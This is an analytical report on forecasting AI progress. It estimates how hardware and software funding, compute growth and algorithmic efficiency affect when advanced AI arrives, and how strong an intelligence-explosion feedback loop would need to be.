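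But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and cheaper compute lets them run more. In the research production function with experimental compute as the only input, a lasting k-fold increase in compute eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by a factor of k^(λ/β). Ordinary growth in compute raises efficiency in the same way, so the two effects cancel and AI again arrives ln k / ln g years sooner, or 1.4 years for a tenfold gain at fivefold annual growth. In that case, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the extra algorithmic progress would come within a year if λ lies between 0.5 and 1.

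AI would probably arrive between 0.6 and 1.4 years sooner, depending on how much of algorithmic progress comes from experiments. Developers who got the gain in 2033 would have run more experiments by 2036 than developers who first got it in 2036, so they would keep a small, shrinking lead after that.

### A model that ties time horizons to compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments account for all of it. They begin with two observations about 2019–2025: the time horizon of leading AI systems grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months, and so did the compute that developers used for training and experiments. Their model takes the research production function, with the compute used for experiments (E) as the only research input, and adds one equation:

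Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, and C is training compute. F can be almost any smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.

This means that the time horizon grows in proportion to the combined growth of C and A. The factor of proportion, ε, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the production function, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a steady share of total compute, the result is

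growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The growth rates of compute and the time horizon were both constant from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

The proportionality depends heavily on the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic research. Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily for six years, but many explanations fit that pattern, and the number of researchers was rising too. Whitfill and colleagues test the assumption by adding human researchers to the model. If OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding researchers in this way changes the result little. The model also assumes that AI systems will not accelerate progress by doing the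 research themselves, and it would no longer apply if they did.

They tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. One shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation across 30 data points spanning roughly four orders of magnitude of compute.

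The line levelled off for the largest models, possibly because they had too little data for their size. Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same body of text. When the researchers counted only the compute that an ideally balanced model would have needed to perform as well, the shared slope accounted for 95%. They estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with unchanged algorithms, makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. That is about one and a half doublings, or eleven months of progress on the seven-month trend.

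This support is fairly weak because it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. A constant ε is also compatible with theoretical models in which algorithms improve for reasons unrelated to compute, and in which a hardware slowdown would delay AI progress much less.

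### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace, so their forecast leaves out any change a new computing paradigm might bring.

The slowdown delays AI's ability to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability by four years, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because AI reaches them after growth has slowed.

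The delays may be even longer if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real. In a version of the model where each doubling of compute helps a little less than the one before, even the modest milestone of one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

These delays give new hardware more time to affect when AI arrives. A chip that reached the market in 2031 would come two years after AI could do one-month tasks on the fast path, but two years before on the slow path, where each doubling it provided would also bring that date forward by more. A funder who expects the spending boom to continue should therefore expect new hardware to make much less difference than one who expects the boom to end.

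If the proportionality holds in 2026 and compute keeps growing fivefold a year, time horizons should keep doubling about every seven months. For them to double every four months, compute would have to grow about 17-fold a year.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests AI is progressing faster than the model predicts. Epoch AI's dashboard still shows compute growing fivefold a year on average since 2020. But Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, whereas on the 2019–2025 trend, AI wouldn't be able to do even one-month software tasks until 2029. The comparison is indirect because research projects differ from METR's software tasks. The average since 2020 could also hide a recent acceleration in compute growth.

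If time horizons are growing faster than compute, another input must be contributing more than the model assumes. One candidate is inference, which the compute figures leave out. An AI that reasons for longer can finish longer tasks without extra training. A faster trend also means that each hardware gain saves less time. If time horizons doubled every four months, the one and a half doublings from ten times the training compute would save six months instead of eleven.

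### What AI researchers think compute contributed

AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, has asked them how much less progress AI would have made with less of each input. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording and median answers.

| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
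| Falling cost of computing | Costs fell fivefold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training data | Half as much effort on data sets over a decade | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much algorithmic progress over a decade | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much money over a decade | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as much research effort over a decade | 25% |

In the next year's much larger survey, with 2,778 respondents, cheaper computing again ranked first among the five inputs, while algorithms dropped to the bottom along with research effort. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, thought the answers were similar enough across the inputs to count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

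The ranking supports hardware funding less than it appears to, because the questions behind it are not comparable. Halving a budget halves the computation a laboratory can buy. If computing costs fall fivefold instead of 20-fold, hardware ends up four times as expensive as it would have been, so the same budget buys only a quarter as much. The question about algorithms involves halving a result, while the one about researchers involves halving an input. Computing costs might have ranked first simply because that question described the biggest loss.

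There are other reasons to doubt the survey answers. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that opinions about every input varied widely and that more respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%. Those answers imply that halving one input for ten years would have had no effect at all or would have prevented all progress. Both are hard to believe, and the researchers suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

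The median answer from 2022 also conflicts with an estimate based on compute growth. At 49% a year, price-performance takes about seven and a half years to improve 20-fold. If total compute grew fivefold a year over that period, it doubled about 17 times, and losing two of those doublings would be a loss of around 11%, not 60%. Respondents may have reasoned that expensive hardware would have kept investors and researchers away from deep learning altogether, which is plausible for the early 2010s. They may also have measured progress in a way that gives the latest doublings more weight, but we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

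The 2022 and 2023 answers suggest that AI researchers thought cheap computing mattered a great deal, but the 2022 percentages are best left out of forecasts. AI Impacts has since published another round, conducted in December 2024. It may have asked about the inputs again, since it tends to keep the same questions (its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round's questions as nearly identical to the previous year's). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the new round, mainly covers arrival dates and risks.

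### When people expect advanced AI

Current forecasts range from next year to the end of the century. At the early end, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, which is the early end of a range rather than its middle.

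The wider research community expects advanced AI later, though its estimates have moved earlier over time. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the December 2024 round, as Portfolio reports. Forecasters on the website Metaculus also moved their estimate for a related question earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to the journal version of the 2023 survey.

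The 2042 date comes from answers AI Impacts collected almost two years ago, and only 10% of the researchers it invited replied. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample.

The answers depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in the latest round about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. In the 2023 round, respondents asked to give a year for a set probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a set year put them 34 years away. That 17-year difference is as large as the effect of a thousandfold hardware gain when only price-performance is growing.

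In a smaller poll from October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. With so few respondents, each share could easily be off by eight percentage points, but the poll is recent and shows how much forecasts depend on the definition.

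These forecasts may already assume new hardware, so none of them is a due date as the window table uses the term. If a researcher who answers 2042 is counting on new hardware in the 2030s, the date without it would be later.

### Which hardware could arrive in time

The next table shows how much earlier AI would reach milestones otherwise due in 2028, 2035 and 2042 with each of three hypothetical devices. The low end of each range assumes that compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and the high end assumes that growth has slowed to twofold a year by 2029. The first device is almost ready for sale. The launch dates for the other two follow the rough guesses of four to seven years for a chip that existing factories can make and twenty years for one that needs new materials.

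| Device | Large sales begin | Advantage at launch | Due 2028 | Due 2035 | Due 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished accelerator | 2029 | 2× | none | 0.4–1.0 years | 0.4–1.0 years |
| Photonic chip, now a good prototype | 2033 | 10× | none | 1.4–2.0 years | 1.4–3.3 years |
| Device that needs a new material | 2046 | 100× | none | none | none |

If advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, no hardware research that begins now can change the date. Neurophos plans its first commercial systems for 2028, and even if it keeps to that schedule, data centres would need time to install them in large numbers. Only spending on machines that factories can already make could still affect the date, and the big technology firms' budgets for those machines are far larger than any grant. New hardware might still affect how fast AI improves after advanced AI arrives.

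If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in the mid-2030s, the most promising chips to fund are those that already have a good prototype, because they could reach the market in time. A funder who brought their launch forward by a year or two could bring advanced AI forward by a similar amount. Work on shared obstacles, such as converters, packaging and software for new accelerators, is also most likely to help in this scenario, because it could bring several candidates to market sooner.

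If compute doubles every year, hardware that gives a tenfold gain brings a milestone due in 2042 forward by 3.3 years, whether it launches in 2033 or 2036. A funder can therefore change the date only by supporting hardware that would otherwise arrive after about 2039 or never. This favours funding neglected research over start-ups that already have investors. The device that needs a new material would still arrive too late without help, but a programme that cut its development from twenty years to twelve would bring its launch forward to 2038. If the device kept its hundredfold advantage, AI would reach the milestone that same year, four years early.

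All of this assumes that a lack of compute is holding AI back. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of the researchers thought that artificial general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods are enough. If the 52% are right, and the breakthrough would otherwise come in 2040, a tenfold gain in 2033 would bring artificial general intelligence forward only if cheaper experiments led someone to the breakthrough sooner.

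## Funding new approaches to AI software

A better training method can run on chips already in data centres. If artificial general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, as half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll believe, that breakthrough could change AI within months of its discovery. Funding software research is therefore a quicker way to get more capable AI than funding hardware research. However, a funder has less control over who benefits, because competitors can copy an idea at almost no cost.

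### How software bets differ from hardware bets

A photonic chip with a good prototype may need four to seven years to reach large sales. The Transformer, a software design, spread much faster. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI had used it to train its first GPT model. ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022, but in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that developers spent most of those five years scaling up. They now have enough compute to try a new method at full size almost immediately.

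Training methods are also easier to copy than chips, because a rival needs a factory to make a chip but may be able to learn a training method from a short paper. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months and with less training compute. When an idea spreads this quickly, the developers with the most compute soon use it, regardless of who funded the research. A laboratory can limit this effect by keeping its method secret, at least until someone else finds the same idea.

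Software research still depends on hardware for its experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Other ideas work only in larger models. For example, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of money with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but it works well with recent models.

Early research needs people more than chips. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 American AI researchers. About 90% rated specialised talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% gave large amounts of compute that rating. With twice the budget, about half would have hired people first, and about a fifth would have bought compute. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey were academics, and the survey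 took place before ChatGPT was released. Researchers who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it, and their answers are a better guide to work on today's large models.

### How fast software improves

The familiar figure of threefold a year comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. A second Epoch AI analysis, from 2025, gives about sixfold, with results ranging from twofold to 50-fold across model families. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives the highest of the main estimates. The paper covers 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, MIRI measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it fell. The median result was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward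 the levels MIRI trusted most was about 60-fold.

These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how much less compute it takes over time to match an existing model. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting ignores the compute used to train the larger model, so it counts the whole saving as better software. But the arrival of advanced AI depends on the first model to reach a new level of capability, and distillation doesn't produce that model.

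The data are also thin. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results by relying on assumptions, which can introduce other errors. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who led the work tying time horizons to compute, has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

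The time a breakthrough saves depends on how fast algorithms are already improving. A method that makes training ten times as efficient saves as much time as a tenfold hardware gain, which is 0.85 years if algorithms improve threefold a year. If algorithms at the frontier improved 20-fold a year, which is MIRI's overall guess for catch-up progress, the same method would save 0.5 years.

### Gains that depend on scale

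According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the efficiency gains found in Epoch AI's 2024 study amount to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, they removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. A modern Transformer with all the tested improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

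The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, and extending that trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. A second change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. Two years later, a DeepMind team showed that developers should increase model size and training data equally, which adds a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. The other changes counted add a 2.6-fold gain. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of those doublings.

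This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But if the result is roughly right, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions came from running two inventions on more and more compute. A series of increasingly large Transformers with the same design becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but no more efficient when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

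Better data explain another part of the gains, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training small models on every combination of seven model designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both gave only about a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied. Careful filtering of text may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

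| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Designs and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Dependence on scale makes new ideas hard to judge. Suppose a new method matches the Transformer at 10^20 operations, and its relative efficiency then grows as compute to the power 0.2. That is about half as fast as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew in the experiments. At 10^18 operations per dollar, single training runs would give these results:

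| Compute in the test | Cost of one run | Efficiency relative to a Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | $1 | 0.4× |
| 10^20 | $100 | 1× |
| 10^22 | $10,000 | 2.5× |
| 10^24 | $1 million | 6.3× |
| 10^26 | $100 million | 16× |

A student with a small budget would conclude that the method was less than half as good as existing ones, while a large company would find it 16 times better. The student could still spot its promise by testing it at several sizes and looking at the trend. That takes many more runs, because each size needs its own tuning, and few academic groups can afford it. Funding such tests could bring a good idea forward by years, especially one the hardware lottery has held back.

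A contributor to the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever ideas in AI software would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive. If so, funding software research has less effect when compute stops growing.

### Laboratories working on alternatives

Investors put large sums into alternatives to language models in 2025 and 2026. Many of these alternatives are world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change so that an AI system can test possible actions in simulation before choosing one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, which raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026. He thinks that language models cannot lead to human-level AI but that other kinds of deep learning might.

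LeCun's group at Meta published an early test of this approach in June 2025. Its model, V-JEPA 2, was trained on more than a million hours of video and learned to predict abstract descriptions of the missing parts of a scene rather than every pixel. The researchers then trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and place them elsewhere. This is impressive for so little robot data, but moving objects on a table is far simpler than doing research or running a company.

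World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February 2026, including $200 million from the design-software company Autodesk. Its product, Marble, turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes. Designers and film-makers may pay for this even if it never contributes to advanced AI. Flapping Airplanes, which launched in January 2026 with $180 million, is looking for methods that learn from much less data. Its founders take the human brain as evidence that this is possible, since people learn language from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs.

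Brain-inspired methods have also produced striking results in small models, but it can be hard to tell which part of a method produced them. In 2025, the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which is loosely based on the brain and has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. With only 27 million parameters, it solved 32% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, found that an ordinary Transformer of similar size did nearly as well when it replaced the two modules. Most of the benefit came from refining each answer repeatedly, a technique other developers could add to their systems.

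AMI Labs, World Labs and Flapping Airplanes together raised about $2.2 billion in these rounds. A $10 million grant would add less than half a percent to that total, and investors might have supplied the same money anyway. A grant would probably achieve more at a university group whose ideas have not yet attracted investors.

### The case for a sudden breakthrough with little compute

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a new paradigm could produce superintelligence quickly and on very modest hardware. His argument depends on several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

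By Byrnes's definition, a true artificial general intelligence could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He believes that language models will never do this, however much developers scale them up or improve their training, but he doesn't argue for this view. The claim will look much weaker if AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, as the extrapolations that Chan and colleagues report suggest.

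Byrnes's second claim is that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered yet. The human cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome. With that same design, people have developed farming, science and rockets. Byrnes argues that companies could have missed such a valuable algorithm because simple ideas can take a long time to find, as wheeled suitcases did. The brain shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but the genome's small size doesn't make that algorithm easy to work out.

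Byrnes also guesses that this algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The largest of those models took between about 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that would cost roughly $2,000 to $20,000 today. He bases this guess on his views about which calculations the brain performs. Neuroscientists disagree about how the cortex works, so an estimate of its computing needs could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

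Finally, Byrnes claims that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. Language models learn quickly by imitating human writing, but human knowledge limits how far imitation can take them. Brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to a human level would be hard, but going further would take little extra work. Byrnes expects the whole transition to take two years or less, and he thinks it could happen within a single training run.

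That last claim is the easiest to doubt. Evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. Developers could combine them with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Large companies could also run an inefficient version long before anyone got it working on a gaming card. If an early version needed a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes expects, training it would take about as much compute as training a language model did in 2022, which leading developers can easily afford. Advanced AI would then arrive sooner and more gradually than in his scenario.

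Byrnes answers that a partial version would attract little interest, because language models could already do everything it could. He also finds some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer add up to about a tenfold gain. He infers that researchers get close to the best version of a method quite fast, which would make slow progress to superintelligence less likely. He rightly considers this weak evidence, since it comes from a single technology. The jump could also look sudden to outsiders even if it followed decades of work.

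### If present methods get there first

The opposing view is that a new paradigm would make little difference to when advanced AI arrives. Present methods may get there before anyone finds a replacement. Even if they stall, the big laboratories could switch to the best available idea. Alexander expects a stall to cause a few months of confusion while developers try existing proposals, after which scaling would continue from where it stopped.

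He also argues that a new paradigm may not be far away. His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In his version, the chance of waiting at least another t years for the next advance is T/(T + t). The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years.

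The rule's reliability depends on the choice of starting point. Alexander's list of landmarks includes models that reason at length, which appeared in 2024, and counting from there gives a 25% chance of the next landmark within eight months. The rule also does not predict whether the next advance will be the one that advanced AI needs. It is still a useful correction to the common belief that advanced AI is decades away if it needs a new paradigm.

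There is some evidence that large developers absorb new ideas. Millidge saw more of this in 2025 than in earlier years. DeepSeek had adopted a form of attention that needs much less memory, and some developers were replacing the standard training procedure with a newer one, Muon. But these changes fit into existing systems. A brain-like algorithm that shared almost nothing with a Transformer would be harder to adopt, though it could still run on the same chips.

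### What another dollar would do

If Byrnes is right, extra research money could have an unusually direct effect because, unlike new hardware, the discovery would not need factories or customers to make a difference. Suppose the discovery is otherwise 15 years away, near the middle of his rough range of 5 to 25 years, and the field spends $200 million a year. With λ at 0.5, adding $10 million a year would bring the expected discovery forward by 4.3 months. Since the new method would need few chips and little further research, advanced AI would also arrive about four months sooner. The field's budget and the value of λ are invented for this example.

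Byrnes would rather the discovery came later, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. He warns that researchers often describe work on new paradigms with words like "robustness" and "interpretability", which appeal to people worried about AI. A funder who wants to make AI safer could therefore speed up the development Byrnes fears most. Withholding funding would somewhat delay progress in a small field, unless other funders stepped in.

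Alexander thinks the same $10 million would matter mainly if progress stalled. If developers then needed six months to find a method that worked, and earlier tests of candidate methods cut that to three, the money would bring advanced AI forward by three months. Without a stall, the money would have almost no effect on when it arrives. Improvements to present methods would still help, but large companies already pay for so much of this research that a small funder would add little.

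New software could change when advanced AI arrives even if it is only a year or two away. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient, researchers find it at the start of 2027 and developers take six months to adopt it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a milestone due in mid-2028 would arrive about ten months early, in August or September 2027. New hardware could not reach data centres in time.

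How many of those ten months the funding accounts for depends on when someone else would have found the method. If a rival was three months behind, developers would have adopted the rival's version in October 2027. By then a tenfold gain would have been enough to reach the milestone at once, so the funding brought it forward by only about five weeks. If nobody else would have found the method in time, the funding brought the milestone forward by the full ten months. Few grants have much chance of producing such a method, though, and a grant with a one-in-a-hundred chance would bring the expected date forward by about three days. The chance also falls as the date gets closer, because a new research group needs time to hire people and run its first experiments. If the earliest forecasts are right, money would do more for a group that already has a promising result and lacks only the compute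 to test it at scale.

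## Effects on an intelligence explosion

Even if new hardware arrives too late to affect how soon AI systems can do their own research, it could still affect how fast they improve afterwards. The size of this effect depends on what those systems improve first.

### Three feedback loops

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and code used to build their successors. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

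| Loop | Slowest step | Rough delay at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training the next model | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | Designing, making and testing a new chip | Two to three years with existing technology |
| Chip production | Building and equipping a factory | Several years |

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. If the software loop is strong enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion without any new chips. If it is too weak, adding better chip technology might be enough. Otherwise, AI would also have to expand chip production. Funding for new hardware directly affects the chip-technology loop. It also affects the software loop, because AI researchers need chips to run on.

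There is also a financial loop, which needs no robots. Cunningham and colleagues point out that more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. AI companies already benefit from this, although investors still fund much of their spending.

### When software progress speeds up on fixed hardware

The research production function shows how strong the software loop has to be. Suppose AI systems can do every part of software research and the number of chips stays the same. When algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many. Research input therefore rises in proportion to A, and A can take the place of R in the equation:

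dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × A^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so as A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. At the threshold, where λ/β = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time.

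The table shows three runs in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. The first and last runs are examples from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). The middle run uses the ratio that *GATE* assumes for software.

| Doubling of software | Days if λ/β = 0.7 | Days if λ/β = 1.25 | Days if λ/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
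| Second | 41 | 26 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 23 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 20 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 17 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | 117 | 74 |

Even below the threshold, software improves 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this rate is roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress, which includes gains from more and better chips. With a ratio of 3, the equation gives infinite progress after 82 days, so some physical limit would have to slow progress before then.

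The runs differ less if AI researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 0.5 and the same three ratios, each doubling takes 1.16, 0.93 or 0.79 times as long as the one before, instead of 1.35, 0.87 or 0.63 times.

The one-month starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and that the chips used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. The copies would far outnumber any company's research staff, but the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then initially do the work of only a few thousand people.

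### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate λ/β by comparing how often software efficiency doubled with how often total research effort doubled. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Only image recognition and reinforcement learning rely on the deep learning methods behind current AI, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than compute.

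Eth and Davidson raise these figures because the figures leave out some kinds of progress. Developers also improve models after training, for example by giving them tools, and many software advances create new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones. They think accounting for each omission might double the ratio, and their best guess is between about 1 and 4. The adjustments are largely a matter of judgement. Without them, the most relevant estimate is only modestly above 1, and its range spans the threshold.

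The condition also assumes that people are no longer needed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when AI can do some research tasks but not others. In it, each 1% improvement in technology raises the research input from a unit of compute by one fixed percentage and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by another fixed percentage. Because the tasks depend on one another, running more AI researchers helps less and less unless AI also takes over the human tasks. Human researchers could respond by concentrating on those tasks. If AI did 95% of the work, the remaining 5% could get up to 20 times as much human attention as before.

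### Whether AI researchers would run out of chips

AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to do experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips could generate far more ideas than it could test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

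The strength of the objection depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When it is below 1, thinking and compute are each of limited use without the other.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and research depends equally on compute and labour:

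research input = 1 / (0.5/compute + 0.5/labour)

If labour and compute both start at 1, research input is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it to only 2. Ten times as much compute would raise that limit to 20. If σ is this low, new hardware would matter far more during an intelligence explosion than any number of extra AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case. In the notation used here, with γ as the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

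| Elasticity of substitution | Software progress accelerates on fixed hardware if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ/β > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. The middle case is also demanding. A summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective return to research to a third. The ratio λ/β would then have to exceed 3, near the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

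Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period while wages rose. If firms can easily substitute compute for labour, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate is σ = 2.58.

But the experiments also got bigger. A test large enough to be informative in 2016 might reveal little about a model trained on thousands of times as much compute. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a firm could run. Each of these became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. In this version σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more of these large experiments.

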